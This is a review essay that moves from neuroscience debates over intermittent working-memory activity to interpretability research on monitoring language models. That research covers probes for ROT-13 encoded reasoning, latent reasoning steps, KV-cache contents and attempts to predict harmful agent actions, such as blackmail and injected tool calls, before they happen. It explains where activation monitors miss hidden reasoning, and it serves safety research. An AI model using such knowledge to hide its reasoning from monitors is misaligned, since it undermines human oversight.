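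### On and Off states within a trial

In *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024) recorded neural activity with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles that recorded from 384 sites along 3.84 mm. Over 25 sessions with three monkeys, they recorded an average of 329 units per session. A unit is either one neuron or a few whose spikes the software can't separate. The memory delay lasted 1.4 to 1.6 seconds.

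At each moment of each trial, a linear classifier trained on the other trials chose between the true cue location and the opposite one. The researchers used the probability it gave to the true location, which they call confidence, to measure how much the firing revealed about the memory. Average accuracy stayed above chance throughout the delay, but on single trials confidence repeatedly dropped to about 0.5, the level of a guess, and then recovered.

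They labelled a stretch of time On if confidence was significantly higher than that of classifiers trained on shuffled labels, and Off if the difference was clearly not significant for at least 50 milliseconds. On states lasted 192 milliseconds on average and Off states 146. In 19 of the 25 sessions, a two-state model of the confidence values predicted held-out trials better than a one-state model.

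The evidence for large swings in confidence is stronger than the evidence for exactly two states. The one-state model fit the data less well because it couldn't account for the broad spread of confidence values, but a signal that varied smoothly over a wide range could also produce that spread. Trials averaged 2.35 On states and 3.74 Off states, which together cover about one second of a trial of nearly 1.5 seconds, and confidence was in between for most of the remaining time.

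Noise would make a classifier's confidence fluctuate even if the memory signal were constant. Panichello and colleagues tested for this by using half of the units to label On and Off states and examining the other half. In the held-out units, cue location explained 8.2% of the variance in firing rate during On states and 0.7% during Off states, when their average firing rate also fell back to its pre-cue level. Noise confined to the classifier's own units couldn't produce this result, so the lapses must be shared across the site. To check whether the neurons had switched to a different code, the researchers also trained classifiers on Off states alone, but these did not reliably beat chance.

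### The remembered location in the connections

If firing at the site sometimes carries no information about the location, the monkey must store the location elsewhere or in another form. Panichello and colleagues looked for it in the relative timing of spikes in pairs of units. They counted two units as functionally connected if one tended to fire within 10 milliseconds of the other, after correcting for slower changes they shared. About 1.4% of pairs met this criterion.

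They mapped these connections for each cue location and counted the connections that appeared in one map but not in another. The maps differed more than maps made with shuffled cue labels, even when the researchers used only spikes from Off states. Pairs of units that had both responded to a particular cue were connected during the delay after that cue 2.5 times as often as expected if responding to the cue and being connected were independent. Synaptic models predict this, because joint firing should strengthen the synapses between neurons.

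These connections are correlations, though, not measurements of synapses. Soudry and colleagues' simulation showed that unrecorded neurons can create false connections between recorded ones. Panichello and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding pairs that tended to fire at exactly the same moment, but an unrecorded neuron whose signal reaches one cell slightly before the other could still produce a false connection.

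Neurons still fire at their ordinary background rate during Off states, but the researchers had to pool spikes from many trials to find the connections. The maps therefore show that spike timing during Off states depends on the remembered location on average, not that the pattern persists through every Off state of every trial. The maps did not differ significantly during On states ($p = 0.129$), which is slightly awkward for the synaptic account because strengthened synapses should still be there when the neurons fire. The lack of a significant difference may just reflect limited data.

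### Raised firing and missing gaps

Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, found more continuous activity. They recorded 2,297 single units from two monkeys over 13 sessions, using the same type of probe and a three-second delay. They hypothesized that individual neurons pause at different times, so the population keeps firing.

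In an example trial, the total spike count of all 253 units at one site (some of them multi-neuron units) was significantly above its level before the cue in 57 of the delay's 60 intervals, each 50 milliseconds long. Hardly any single unit fired persistently.

Mozumder and colleagues also tested whether neurons with the same preferred location fell silent together. For each of 58 groups of at least five such neurons, they found the longest interval in which no member spiked. Groups that fire more should have shorter gaps, but if whole groups regularly went silent, the length of the silences would largely determine the longest gap, and firing rate would matter less. They compared the real trials with artificial ones that combined neurons from different trials. Firing rate mattered more in the real trials ($p = 0.002$), which suggests that the neurons tended to fire during each other's pauses.

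This is good evidence against complete silence, but the Off states that Panichello and colleagues reported aren't silent. Neurons in that study fired about 5.8 times a second before the cue and returned to roughly that rate during Off states. Five independent neurons firing at random at this rate would produce about four spikes in 146 milliseconds, with only about a 1.4% chance of producing none. Mozumder and colleagues checked their method on simulated data in which they had deleted every spike during the silent periods, so the check doesn't show that the method would detect a return to background firing.

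Mozumder and colleagues also recognise that firing can continue without carrying information about the location, because neurons that prefer other locations could be filling the gaps. They therefore applied the classifier method to seven further sessions with one probe in the prefrontal cortex and another in the posterior parietal cortex, which is further back and also takes part in working memory. On and Off states appeared in both areas. The difference between a neuron's response to its preferred location and its baseline shrank by about three quarters during Off states in its own area. It shrank by 11.7% for prefrontal neurons and 30.3% for parietal neurons during Off states in the other area. The lapses in the two areas therefore partly coincided, but each area kept most of its information when the other lapsed.

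Another test compared real trials with artificial ones, spliced together by taking each neuron's activity from a different trial with the same cue. If all the neurons at a site lost their information together half of the time, a classifier choosing between two locations could be right on at most 75% of real trials, because it would have to guess during the lapses. In spliced trials, about half of the neurons would be informative at any moment, so a classifier using a large population would be right nearly always. Mozumder and colleagues found that splicing made only a small difference. Real trials gave significantly lower accuracy in seven of 13 sessions, higher accuracy in one, and no significant difference in five. The gap was also no larger during the delay than while the cue was on the screen. These results fit shared fluctuations in the strength of the signal better than frequent, complete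 lapses across a site.

### The wrong stimulus and the wrong place

In the example with raised firing in 57 of 60 intervals, the monkey was remembering the site's overall preferred location. In a trial at the same site with a non-preferred location, Mozumder and colleagues found only one interval with firing significantly above baseline. A researcher who had tested only that location would probably have concluded that the site had no persistent activity.

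Constantinidis and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a quiet neuron tested with an arbitrary stimulus is weak evidence against persistent firing, because any one item should activate only a small minority of prefrontal neurons. They add that researchers can also miss persistent firing by recording from the wrong part of the prefrontal cortex. Lundqvist answers that neurons rarely receive their ideal stimulus in everyday life, and that whole populations probably contribute to behaviour. That is a reasonable point about how memory works in general, but it doesn't make a negative result from a badly chosen stimulus any more informative.

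The warning applies less to Panichello and colleagues, who tested all eight locations and found similar average accuracy for each, from 67 to 74%. Their results are more open to the objection that an Off state at one probe might be a local lapse while other sites continue to hold the memory. Mozumder and colleagues point out that a single probe samples roughly one column of cortex, a narrow vertical group of cells, whose neurons are probably more strongly correlated than neurons further apart. Panichello and colleagues write that their probes crossed several columns, since the recorded neurons preferred many different locations, but a few columns along one probe are still a tiny part of the prefrontal cortex.

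Travelling waves could have the same effect. If raised activity moves across the cortex, a fixed probe will record an On state as it arrives and an Off state after it has passed. Mozumder and colleagues say they can't rule this out with their own probes.

### What would decide between the accounts

The two studies agree on more than their titles suggest. Both found that the information in a site's firing rises and falls within a trial, and neither found a clear rhythm in these changes. Both also linked Off states to worse performance, though Mozumder and colleagues' evidence is weaker. Both accept that synapses may help hold the memory during the lapses. They disagree about how complete the lapses are and whether they extend beyond the recorded site.

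| | Panichello and colleagues | Mozumder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cue and delay | 0.05 s, then 1.4–1.6 s | 0.5 s, then 3 s |
| Areas recorded together | One | One in 13 sessions, two in 7 |
| Main evidence | Classifier confidence on single trials | Pooled firing, silent gaps and spliced trials |
| Location signal during Off states | Variance explained fell from 8.2% to 0.7% | Response difference shrank by about three quarters |
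| Units used to measure the loss | Held out from the labelling | Same units as the labelling, except between areas |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the analysis. Pooled firing can stay high while information about the location disappears, so the 57 intervals and the Off states could both occur in the same trial. The remaining loss of signal is harder to compare because the studies measured it differently. Using the same units to label and measure the states also tends to exaggerate the loss. Differences between the tasks, such as a longer cue and a longer delay, might also change how the brain stores the location. The spliced trials are the clearest conflict, and running that test on the recordings of Panichello and colleagues would show whether the difference lies in the data.

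The most useful new experiment would record simultaneously from many probes across the prefrontal and parietal cortex, with hundreds of neurons at each site and every cue location tested. Researchers could then check whether a classifier using all the sites ever drops to chance on a single trial. With eight sites that are each Off half the time, all eight would be Off together only 0.4% of the time if they switched independently, but 50% of the time if they switched in sync. Results from two areas suggest that the switching is closer to independent, but two areas are too few to establish this for the whole network.

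Such a recording could show whether firing somewhere always carries the location. It couldn't show directly that synapses store the location. To test that, researchers would have to intervene, as they would to distinguish a line attractor from a chain. They could briefly suppress the firing across these areas and see whether the memory returns. Lundqvist and colleagues cite experiments in people where researchers could not decode the remembered item from EEG or brain scans for extended periods, but could after an irrelevant image or a magnetic pulse disturbed the cortex. Stored synaptic changes would explain this, but so would continued firing that was too weak for those instruments to detect until the disturbance amplified it.

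## Intermediate reasoning steps that appear briefly inside a model

To name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, a language model may first identify Sally Ride, then California. A monitor might need to detect those steps, but they may be readable at only a few layers or for only a few tokens. Neuroscientists disagree about a similar question, whether a memory held over a delay has to show up in neural firing the whole time.

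### Reasoning in ROT-13

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) created a case where they knew what the intermediate steps were and when they happened. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, to reason in ROT-13 and answer in ordinary English. ROT-13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Sally Ride" becomes "Fnyyl Evqr". They made the training data by converting the model's own English reasoning on about 85,500 user prompts to ROT-13.

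The model correctly answered 72% of 50 test questions like the one about Sally Ride, each with a person and a state as intermediate steps. Allowing for misspellings, the right person appeared in its reasoning 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time.

Anyone who suspects ROT-13 can decode the text without looking at activations. The cipher is useful for research because researchers know what every encoded word means and can check whether the activations reveal it.

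### A probe built from one name

Most probes learn from many labelled examples, but Fang and Marks built each of theirs from one short phrase. For Sally Ride, they gave the model an empty reasoning section followed by her name in English, and recorded the activations at the last token. They then subtracted the activations for random words, to remove whatever most words have in common. If $p_{l,C}$ is the result for concept $C$ at layer $l$, the match at token $t$ is the cosine similarity

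$$\frac{h_t^{(l)}\cdot p_{l,C}}{\|h_t^{(l)}\|\,\|p_{l,C}\|},$$

which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The probes came from English text but also matched mentions of the concept in encoded reasoning. At layer 26, the similarity peaked around the tokens where the reasoning mentioned the concept. To compare layers, Fang and Marks subtracted the similarity of a random control from the similarity at the mention. The difference peaked around layer 20 of 80 and then decayed slowly.

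The slow decay suggests that a probe somewhat above layer 20 would still have worked, though less well. Even a probe at the best layer could miss the concept if it read the wrong tokens. In one transcript about the state where the US president in 1905 was born, the model mentioned Theodore Roosevelt five times, but the last mention came three sentences before the end of its reasoning. The model was writing about Albany by then, so a monitor that read only the final token could have missed Roosevelt.

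If each mention were readable for only four tokens, reading every 16th token would also miss three out of four mentions. With five mentions at unrelated positions, though, it would have a 76% chance of catching at least one.

These probes would also need more work before they could serve as a monitor. Fang and Marks did not set a threshold or measure false alarms, and someone has to choose in advance which concept to look for.

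### Decoding without the key

Fang and Marks's main method, the logit lens, doesn't require a list of concepts. It applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the tokens that this makes most probable. For every word in the encoded reasoning, they measured the probability that the lens gave to the English translation of the word the model was completing. This probability was highest around layer 58.

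The concept probe and the lens therefore work best at layers that are 38 apart. The probe compares a vector with the model's representation of a name, while the lens works only if the vector is already close to the form the model uses for output. At layer 40, the probe's signal was past its peak, but the lens produced mostly unrelated fragments.

To reconstruct whole transcripts, the researchers took the lens's top token at each position and dropped repeated words. A small language model then rewrote the result as readable English, and a larger one graded its similarity to the true reasoning from 0 to 10. Transcripts from layer 58 received much higher grades than those from layer 40. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 hardly helped, but discarding tokens with low scores clearly did. With those tokens removed, the lens output for the question about 1905 began "so figure out capital city state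 where US president 190 was born". The last digit of the year was missing, although ROT-13 leaves digits unchanged.

This is impressive for a method that never uses the cipher, but Fang and Marks used the true translations to identify layer 58 as the best. With an unknown code, a developer would have to try many layers and judge which output made sense. Fang and Marks also point out that their light fine-tuning on translated English may have left the model's English representations mostly intact. A code that emerged during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English as closely.

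### A two-step question as a timetable

Encoded reasoning leaves a written trace, but a model can also take an intermediate step without writing it down, as when it completes "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" with "Yoko Ono". In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the unwritten step, John Lennon, in six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They first removed questions that a model could answer from a shortened version such as "The spouse of *Imagine* is".

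They read the activations with Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into a second prompt and lets the model continue the text. Their second prompt gave short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder, which the copied vector replaced. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, they counted Lennon as readable from that vector.

The table gives their averages over 554 questions of this kind that LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly. The *Imagine* question illustrates the positions.

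| Token position | What the researchers detected | Average layer of first detection | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" | The middle step (Lennon) | 7.7 | 49% |
| From "Imagine" to "is" | Transfer of information that affects the answer | 15.5 | 82% |
| "is" | The answer (Ono) | 16.9 | 71% |
| "is" | The middle step (Lennon) | 18.2 | 34% |
| "is" | A feedforward output that favours the word the model then produces | 33.1 | 69% |

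A monitor that read only "is" at layer 10 would usually have found neither Lennon nor Ono. At layer 20 it would often have found Ono, but Lennon in only about a third of cases. Detecting the middle step (Lennon) early would require reading "Imagine", which a last-token probe skips.

The process is less tidy than the table suggests. Each row averages over the questions where detection succeeded, so the rows cover different questions. This may be why Lennon seems to reach the last token after the answer does, a pattern that also appears in two other models. The table also gives only the layers where steps were first detected, so it doesn't show how long a step stays readable. In LLaMA 2 13B, the middle step was readable at the first position mainly in early layers, but it could also be read from some later layers when Biran and colleagues copied the vector to a point after the second prompt's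 final layer. Whether a step looks brief therefore depends partly on the method used to read it.

Biran and colleagues suspected that models sometimes fail because they identify the intermediate answer too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the next step. To test this, they copied vectors from later layers back to earlier ones at the same position, so that the model processed them again. For 32 to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, copying between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A 40-layer model has 780 such pairs, so some of these successes could be luck, but the result fits their explanation.

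### Answers that appear before the middle steps

The order becomes less regular in longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applied the same method to questions with two to four steps. In Llama 3 8B, the first middle step of a two-step question became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the last token of the name that the question starts from. The answer became readable at layer 10.1, at the last token of the question. With four steps, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, earlier than the first middle step at layer 5.6.

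Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that attention in later layers selects among them. Some of the early answers might also come from shortcuts, because they chose questions only by whether the model answered the full question and each of its parts correctly. Either way, a monitor that finds an answer at layer 4 may have found an association that the model later discards.

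### Tokens that fade

A word's tokens can become unreadable to a linear probe within a few layers. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single activation vector. Accuracy fell sharply in the early layers on the last token of names such as "Star Wars" and of words that the model splits up, such as "northeastern", which Llama 2 processes as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The drop affected both that last token and the ones before it. Other tokens did not show this pattern.

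Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model is replacing the fragments with a representation of the whole word or name. They used a score based on the drop between layers 1 and 9 to pick out likely units of meaning in Wikipedia articles. For Llama 2, 44.9% of the selected sequences were multi-token words or names, compared with 5% for Llama 3, though some of the other Llama 3 sequences were set phrases. The fading is therefore easier to see on average than to use for recognising particular words.

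The result shows that a linear probe becomes less able to read the tokens. "Erasure", taken literally, is too strong a word for this, because Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the vector almost certainly still identifies the text that produced it. Still, a monitor that uses such a probe to look for a particular word could fail at the word's last token in a middle layer and succeed at the same token a few layers earlier.

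### How a faded fact can still be used

Even if a fact had disappeared from the residual stream at one position, later tokens could still use it. The key-value cache stores the keys and values computed from that position's vector at every layer, including the layers where the fact was still readable. The fact has to be in the values, because the keys only determine where attention goes. In tests described in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), models with real keys but synthetic values directed most of their long-range attention to the right passage but did not retrieve the fact in any of 16 attempts.

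Suppose that Lennon can be read from the activations at "Imagine" at layer 8 but has faded by layer 20. The layer-8 value still contains whatever part of that information went into it, and it stays in the cache. The computations for "is" and every later token can read it when they reach layer 8. A computation that has already reached layer 20 can no longer do so.

The same rule limits how the model can use facts that appear late. If it first identifies Lennon at layer 30, later tokens can't read that result below layer 30, which leaves few layers for the second step. Biran and colleagues' back-copying avoids this limit.

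The keys and values at one layer and position contain no information beyond what is in the residual vector there, but a monitor that reads only that vector can miss what the model stored at other layers. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's cache has 36 layers, each with 8 heads of 128 numbers for keys and the same for values. The cache therefore holds 73,728 numbers per token, and the residual vector at one layer directly determines 2,048 of them.

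### Tests of what the cache contains

No published study appears to have trained a safety monitor on keys and values. The earlier hallucination probes listed in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) read the outputs of attention heads or whole layers. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (Wu and Shomali, 2026) comes closest to a direct test.

Wu and Shomali gave models a list of what several boxes contained, then an instruction such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B", then a question about one of the boxes. When the model computed its answer, they blocked attention to the list, leaving only the cached keys and values of the instruction, which names no item. Three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered at most 6% of questions correctly. They then trained a small add-on that changed how the model read the cache but not how it wrote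 to it, and accuracy rose to between 75 and 100%. Since the training couldn't have added anything to the cache, the information needed to answer must have been there already. Training with the list visible never raised accuracy on the blocked test above 25%.

A similar test with code located the information more precisely. After an instruction such as `a = b + 1`, trained readers of Llama 3.1 8B recovered the value of `b` about half the time, almost entirely from the keys and values of the single token `b`. Layers 12 to 15 of 32 mattered most, and layers 8 to 11 contributed less. In Mistral 7B, layers 14 to 17 mattered most. A cache monitor that skipped that token or those layers would have missed the value.

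The untrained model does use this record, but mainly to locate information elsewhere in the prompt. Wu and Shomali inserted the stored keys and values for `a = c + 1` into a prompt that contained `a = b + 1`. The model then answered with the value of `c` plus one in 64% of cases, compared with under 1% without the insertion. When they also hid the line that defined `c`, the model stopped giving that answer.

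The trained add-on works at every layer, so it is far more powerful than a linear probe and may have computed some answers instead of looking them up. It also generalized poorly. Versions trained on values from 10 to 25 got at most 17% right on values from 30 to 45. A cache monitor with the same weakness could work well in testing and fail on cases slightly outside its training data.

Stored values can also matter more than the current vector. Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, studied small models that do part of their reasoning in continuous vectors instead of words. They ran two versions of an arithmetic problem and copied parts of one run into the other to see which changed the answer. In one model based on GPT-2, copying the stored values from layers 8 and 9 produced the expected new answer in 88 to 91% of cases. Copying the keys or the current residual vector worked much less well.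 When they copied the values from all the later layers, they got the expected answer in 20% of cases using only the last reasoning step, and in at least 98% using three or more steps. A probe on this model would therefore need to read stored values from several steps, not just the latest vector or the latest stored values.

That location didn't generalise to other models. In 8B models, the relevant information was in the cache of the prompt, not of the reasoning steps. Three new GPT-2 models trained in the same style solved the problems well, but copying values from layers 8 and 9 gave the expected answer in only 5 to 14% of cases. A developer who had used the first model to decide where to monitor the cache would have had to search again after retraining.

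### How much models do without writing

In 2024, models seemed fairly limited in their ability to reason without writing out the steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reported that models including GPT-4o could not combine two newly taught facts without writing out the middle step, though they could sometimes combine a new fact with one learned in ordinary training.

Newer models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with written reasoning turned off, on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations and on four-digit multiplication. GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of the nested arithmetic problems and 98.5% of the multiplication problems right. The next best model on nested arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.6, got 61.7%, and Qwen3-235B got 11.0%.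 Baherwani and colleagues caution against using the figures as a ranking because they couldn't control how each company ran its model. A monitor that reads only the text has no intermediate steps to check for such answers.

Some models do better if they process meaningless filler before answering. Counting from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on nested arithmetic from 45.8% to 57.0%. To find out where the benefit arises, Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code. A list of animals helped more as filler than a list of Fibonacci numbers. Copying activations from the animal list into a run with the Fibonacci list, at layers 0 to 30 of 94, recovered over 90% of the difference. Copying them at a single position was not enough, so the researchers conclude that the useful signal is spread across the filler.

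This evidence is weaker than it sounds because copying activations at the very bottom of the model is nearly the same as replacing the filler words, so it would recover the benefit wherever the useful computation happened. Probes give better evidence. From layer 15 upwards, the average activation over the filler predicted the correct answer better for the animals than for the numbers. A monitor that pooled activations over the filler might therefore detect computation that doesn't appear in the text, but Baherwani and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

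Filler gives a model more token positions, but not more layers. Attention at one layer passes information from earlier tokens to the next layer up, so the number of layers limits the length of a chain of computation, however many tokens it passes through. The chain can return to the first layer only when the model writes a token and reads it back. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the longest chain that doesn't pass through readable text. In models with public weights, this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as stating that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth.

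If models solve longer problems without writing out their reasoning while their depth hardly changes, they are probably fitting more steps into each pass or doing more in parallel across tokens. Either would make it harder to catch every step with a probe at one layer. Designs that pass internal vectors from one token to the next would remove the limit that depth sets on consecutive unwritten steps, because a chain of them could continue through the whole text. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report this depth, which they can calculate before training begins.

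## Reading a model before it acts

A model that works out intermediate steps without writing them down may also select an action before writing any of it. Agents built on language models send emails, delete files and run code, so a probe that detected a harmful action in advance would give a developer time to stop it. Detecting an action in advance is harder than scoring one the model has already taken, because the probe can't use the action itself.

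A probe that seems to predict harmful actions may only be detecting the situations in which they mostly happen. Such a probe will give a high score before a harmful action, but also when the situation arises and no harmful action follows.

### Three negative results

Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, tested three methods on three families of models.

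In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one direction in activation space perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of the model from the base version (AUROC 1.000). But its score never crossed the threshold in the settings where a monitor would have to work. These were 143 contexts just before the model's turn and 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action after a prefill, an opening that researchers write on the model's behalf. If those 342 cases are independent, the monitor would probably flag fewer than 1% of such cases.

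A monitor can score perfectly on the original contrast by detecting a consistent difference between the two sets of weights, even if that difference has nothing to do with unsafe behaviour. This monitor would have flagged none of the unsafe cases at the fixed threshold, though they might still have scored slightly higher than the safe ones.

Fomin and colleagues tried to predict what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would do next from features at the last token of unsafe prefills. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above always guessing the more common outcome. The same features also predicted the prompt's domain, with an AUROC of 0.999. When they trained on one domain and tested on another, they found no gain in five of the six combinations.

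A probe that detects only the domain can produce numbers like these. Suppose there are three equally common domains, in which the model continues unsafely 5%, 10% and 60% of the time. Such a probe would have an AUROC of 0.83 and be 6.7 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the majority class. The failed transfer fits this explanation, but it would also occur if each domain had its own signal of unsafe continuation, much as Armstrong and colleagues found different directions for correctness on different subjects. Comparing safe and unsafe continuations within one domain would distinguish the two explanations.

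The researchers tested directions that represent emotions in Gemma-3-27B-IT, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The readings were interpretable as emotions, and adding the directions to the activations changed the model's behavior. But no reading could distinguish two versions of the scenario before their inputs differed, because each of the model's states depends only on the input so far. The steering effect also looked less specific to emotion after the researchers steered with directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

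Fomin and colleagues conclude that the readings reflected the prompt, the contrast used to build the probe, or events so far, and were not a robust warning of the coming action. They say any claim of advance warning should hold up in new scenarios, with new actions, and against unrelated concepts. The three failures don't show that prediction is impossible, but they do show that an AUROC of 1.000 can be weak evidence of it.

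### Training on the action instead of the attack

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) argues that such failures can come from the choice of training examples. Sinha used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent finds instructions planted in material such as emails and calendar entries. Qwen2.5-7B made an unsafe tool call in 141 of 240 attacked cases. Another 40 cases had no attack.

A probe trained to separate the unsafe cases from all the others flagged every unsafe case before the tool call, but it also flagged all 99 attacked cases in which the model did nothing unsafe. It had learned to detect planted instructions (AUROC 1.000) and was poor at predicting which attacks would succeed (AUROC 0.672).

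The same kind of probe reached 0.763 when trained only on attacked cases, and a stronger logistic probe reached 0.853, so only part of the improvement comes from the new training contrast. Sinha got 0.896 for Mistral-7B and 0.912 for OLMo-2-7B with the stronger probe. But a classifier that counted words and phrases in the visible text scored 0.855 on Qwen, so predicting the action didn't require activations.

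Sinha offers this as one possible explanation for the earlier negative results but did not rerun those experiments. The explanation fits the Qwen direction, which came from contrasting two models, better than the best Llama probe, which already targeted future behaviour.

### Forecasts during written reasoning

Reasoning models write at length before they answer, which gives a monitor more time. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models, which sometimes refused and sometimes complied. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, had the model answer from there, and recorded the last layer's vector at the end of the sentence. Linear probes on these vectors then predicted whether the answer would be safe.

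The probe had an F1 score of 69 out of 100 on one benchmark when given up to 500 tokens of reasoning from s1.1-7B. GPT-4.1-nano scored 52 using the text, and guessing scored 27. When Chan and colleagues used part of the reasoning to predict the answer the model would give after finishing it, the score rose steadily from about 50 with no reasoning to 75–80 with the full reasoning. Probes trained to predict 50 sentences ahead scored 50 to 60 when given 30 to 40 sentences, but only 35 to 40 when given five or fewer.

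The score of about 50 without any reasoning must come from the request, probably because the model refuses some harmful requests more reliably than others. The later rise is better evidence that the probe tracks a decision as it forms, though the written reasoning also contains clues to that decision. On the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a text classifier matched or beat the probe on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. Chan and colleagues accept that the signal may be only a correlation.

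Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, tried to predict an outcome from much earlier in the text. They ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems. It failed to converge on 76 of them, meaning that it was still reasoning when it reached the 10,000-token limit. They trained probes to predict this failure at nine checkpoints between 50 and 300 tokens. At 50 tokens the AUROC was 0.615, compared with 0.541 for a baseline that used the uncertainty and repetitiveness of the output. The probes beat the baseline at eight of the nine checkpoints. Their average advantage over all nine was 0.035 ($p = 0.063$ for the whole sweep).

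This evidence is weak, and weaker than the AUROCs suggest. Oladri and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value. With five test sets of 40 problems, even a useless probe would then average about 0.53 if they did this to the overall average, or 0.58 if they did it to each test set separately. Difficulty is also a strong rival explanation. A problem's number in its exam, a rough guide to difficulty, correlated with convergence at 0.43. That corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.75, so the number alone would probably have predicted failure better than the activations did.

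Some outcomes may not have been settled by token 50. The researchers ran the model twice with the same settings, always taking the most probable token, and the outcome still changed on at least 11 problems, presumably because of tiny numerical differences.

### Decisions that are readable before any reasoning

Results are stronger for simpler decisions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool, using activations from just before the first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. Steering along the tool-call direction changed the decision in up to 79% of cases, while steering along an unrelated true-or-false direction changed none. The Gemma emotion directions did less well on this kind of control.

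However, the benchmarks vary in whether a suitable tool is available, and the prompt lists the tools. A probe could therefore score well by detecting a mismatch between the request and the list. The researchers also steered the model throughout its response, so the flips show that the direction influences the decision, but not that the model had decided before it began to reason.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested how well hidden states predict whether a model will refuse a question or make up an answer. They were 7.4 percentage points more accurate than word statistics from the prompt. Activations can therefore add information about what a model will do, even in models where they added almost nothing about whether its answer was right.

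### A standard for prospective signals

In *Before the Choice*, Sion sets out five requirements for claiming that activations represent a possible future:

- The researcher defines the future state that the probe has to identify.
- The reading comes before the output, at a stated location.
- The signal changes when the researcher changes that future.
- Controls rule out reconstruction from the prompt, the model's choice or the list of candidates.
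- The probe passes positive controls, works on new cases and has enough data.

A signal that met all five would show that the activations contain information about a possible future, but not that the model had simulated it.

Sion applied this standard to Gemma 4 31B, which had to choose between two paths through a small graph described in the prompt. The probe read the last token before the answer, where it easily identified the model's choice, with scores of about 0.97 to 1.00 depending on the layer. Sion wanted to know whether the probe could also identify a state on the path the model did not choose.

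In the planned test, the probe identified that state in both versions of a graph in only 2.0% of 293 pairs, about the rate expected from guessing. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice did so in 19.5%. Sion then found that the probe couldn't reliably identify even states named in the prompt, so the failure revealed little about the model.

A better probe reached 68.8% accuracy, but only two states were possible at that step, and a control that identified the chosen state and picked the other one reached 81.8%. Sion therefore built pairs of graphs that differed in which unchosen continuation led to a reward, while the choice and the candidates' activations stayed the same. The new probe passed its positive controls but was right about the unchosen continuation only 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing ($p = 0.18$).

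That exploratory result is modest evidence against a readable signal for the rejected path, at one position in one model. The probes did predict the coming action almost perfectly, though only one token in advance.

### Finding out why a probe fails

When a probe fails to predict an action, the model may not have computed the decision yet, or the decision may exist outside the readout set, the places the monitor reads. The probe may also have learned a feature of the prompt that usually accompanies the action, instead of the decision itself.

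A researcher can check whether the decision is already settled by rerunning the model many times from the same point and counting how often it takes the action. This requires no probe, and it shows the limit on how well any probe could do. Suppose the model takes the action 20% of the time from half of the starting points and 80% of the time from the rest. A probe that estimated these chances exactly would still have an AUROC of only 0.80. The best Llama probe scored about the same, so part of its shortfall may reflect decisions that were not yet settled.

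If every rerun ends the same way, the text so far determines the outcome, but the model may still have to compute it. Reading activations at later points can show when it does. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, predicted yes-or-no answers from the last token before the reasoning. The AUROC was above 0.9 on most tasks but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most. They infer that models work out those answers while reasoning. But the pattern doesn't hold across models within that task. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the most readable answers before the reasoning, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least readable. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed four points along the reasoning and found that the decision became readable late. It also notes that activations after the reasoning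 may simply copy what the model has written.

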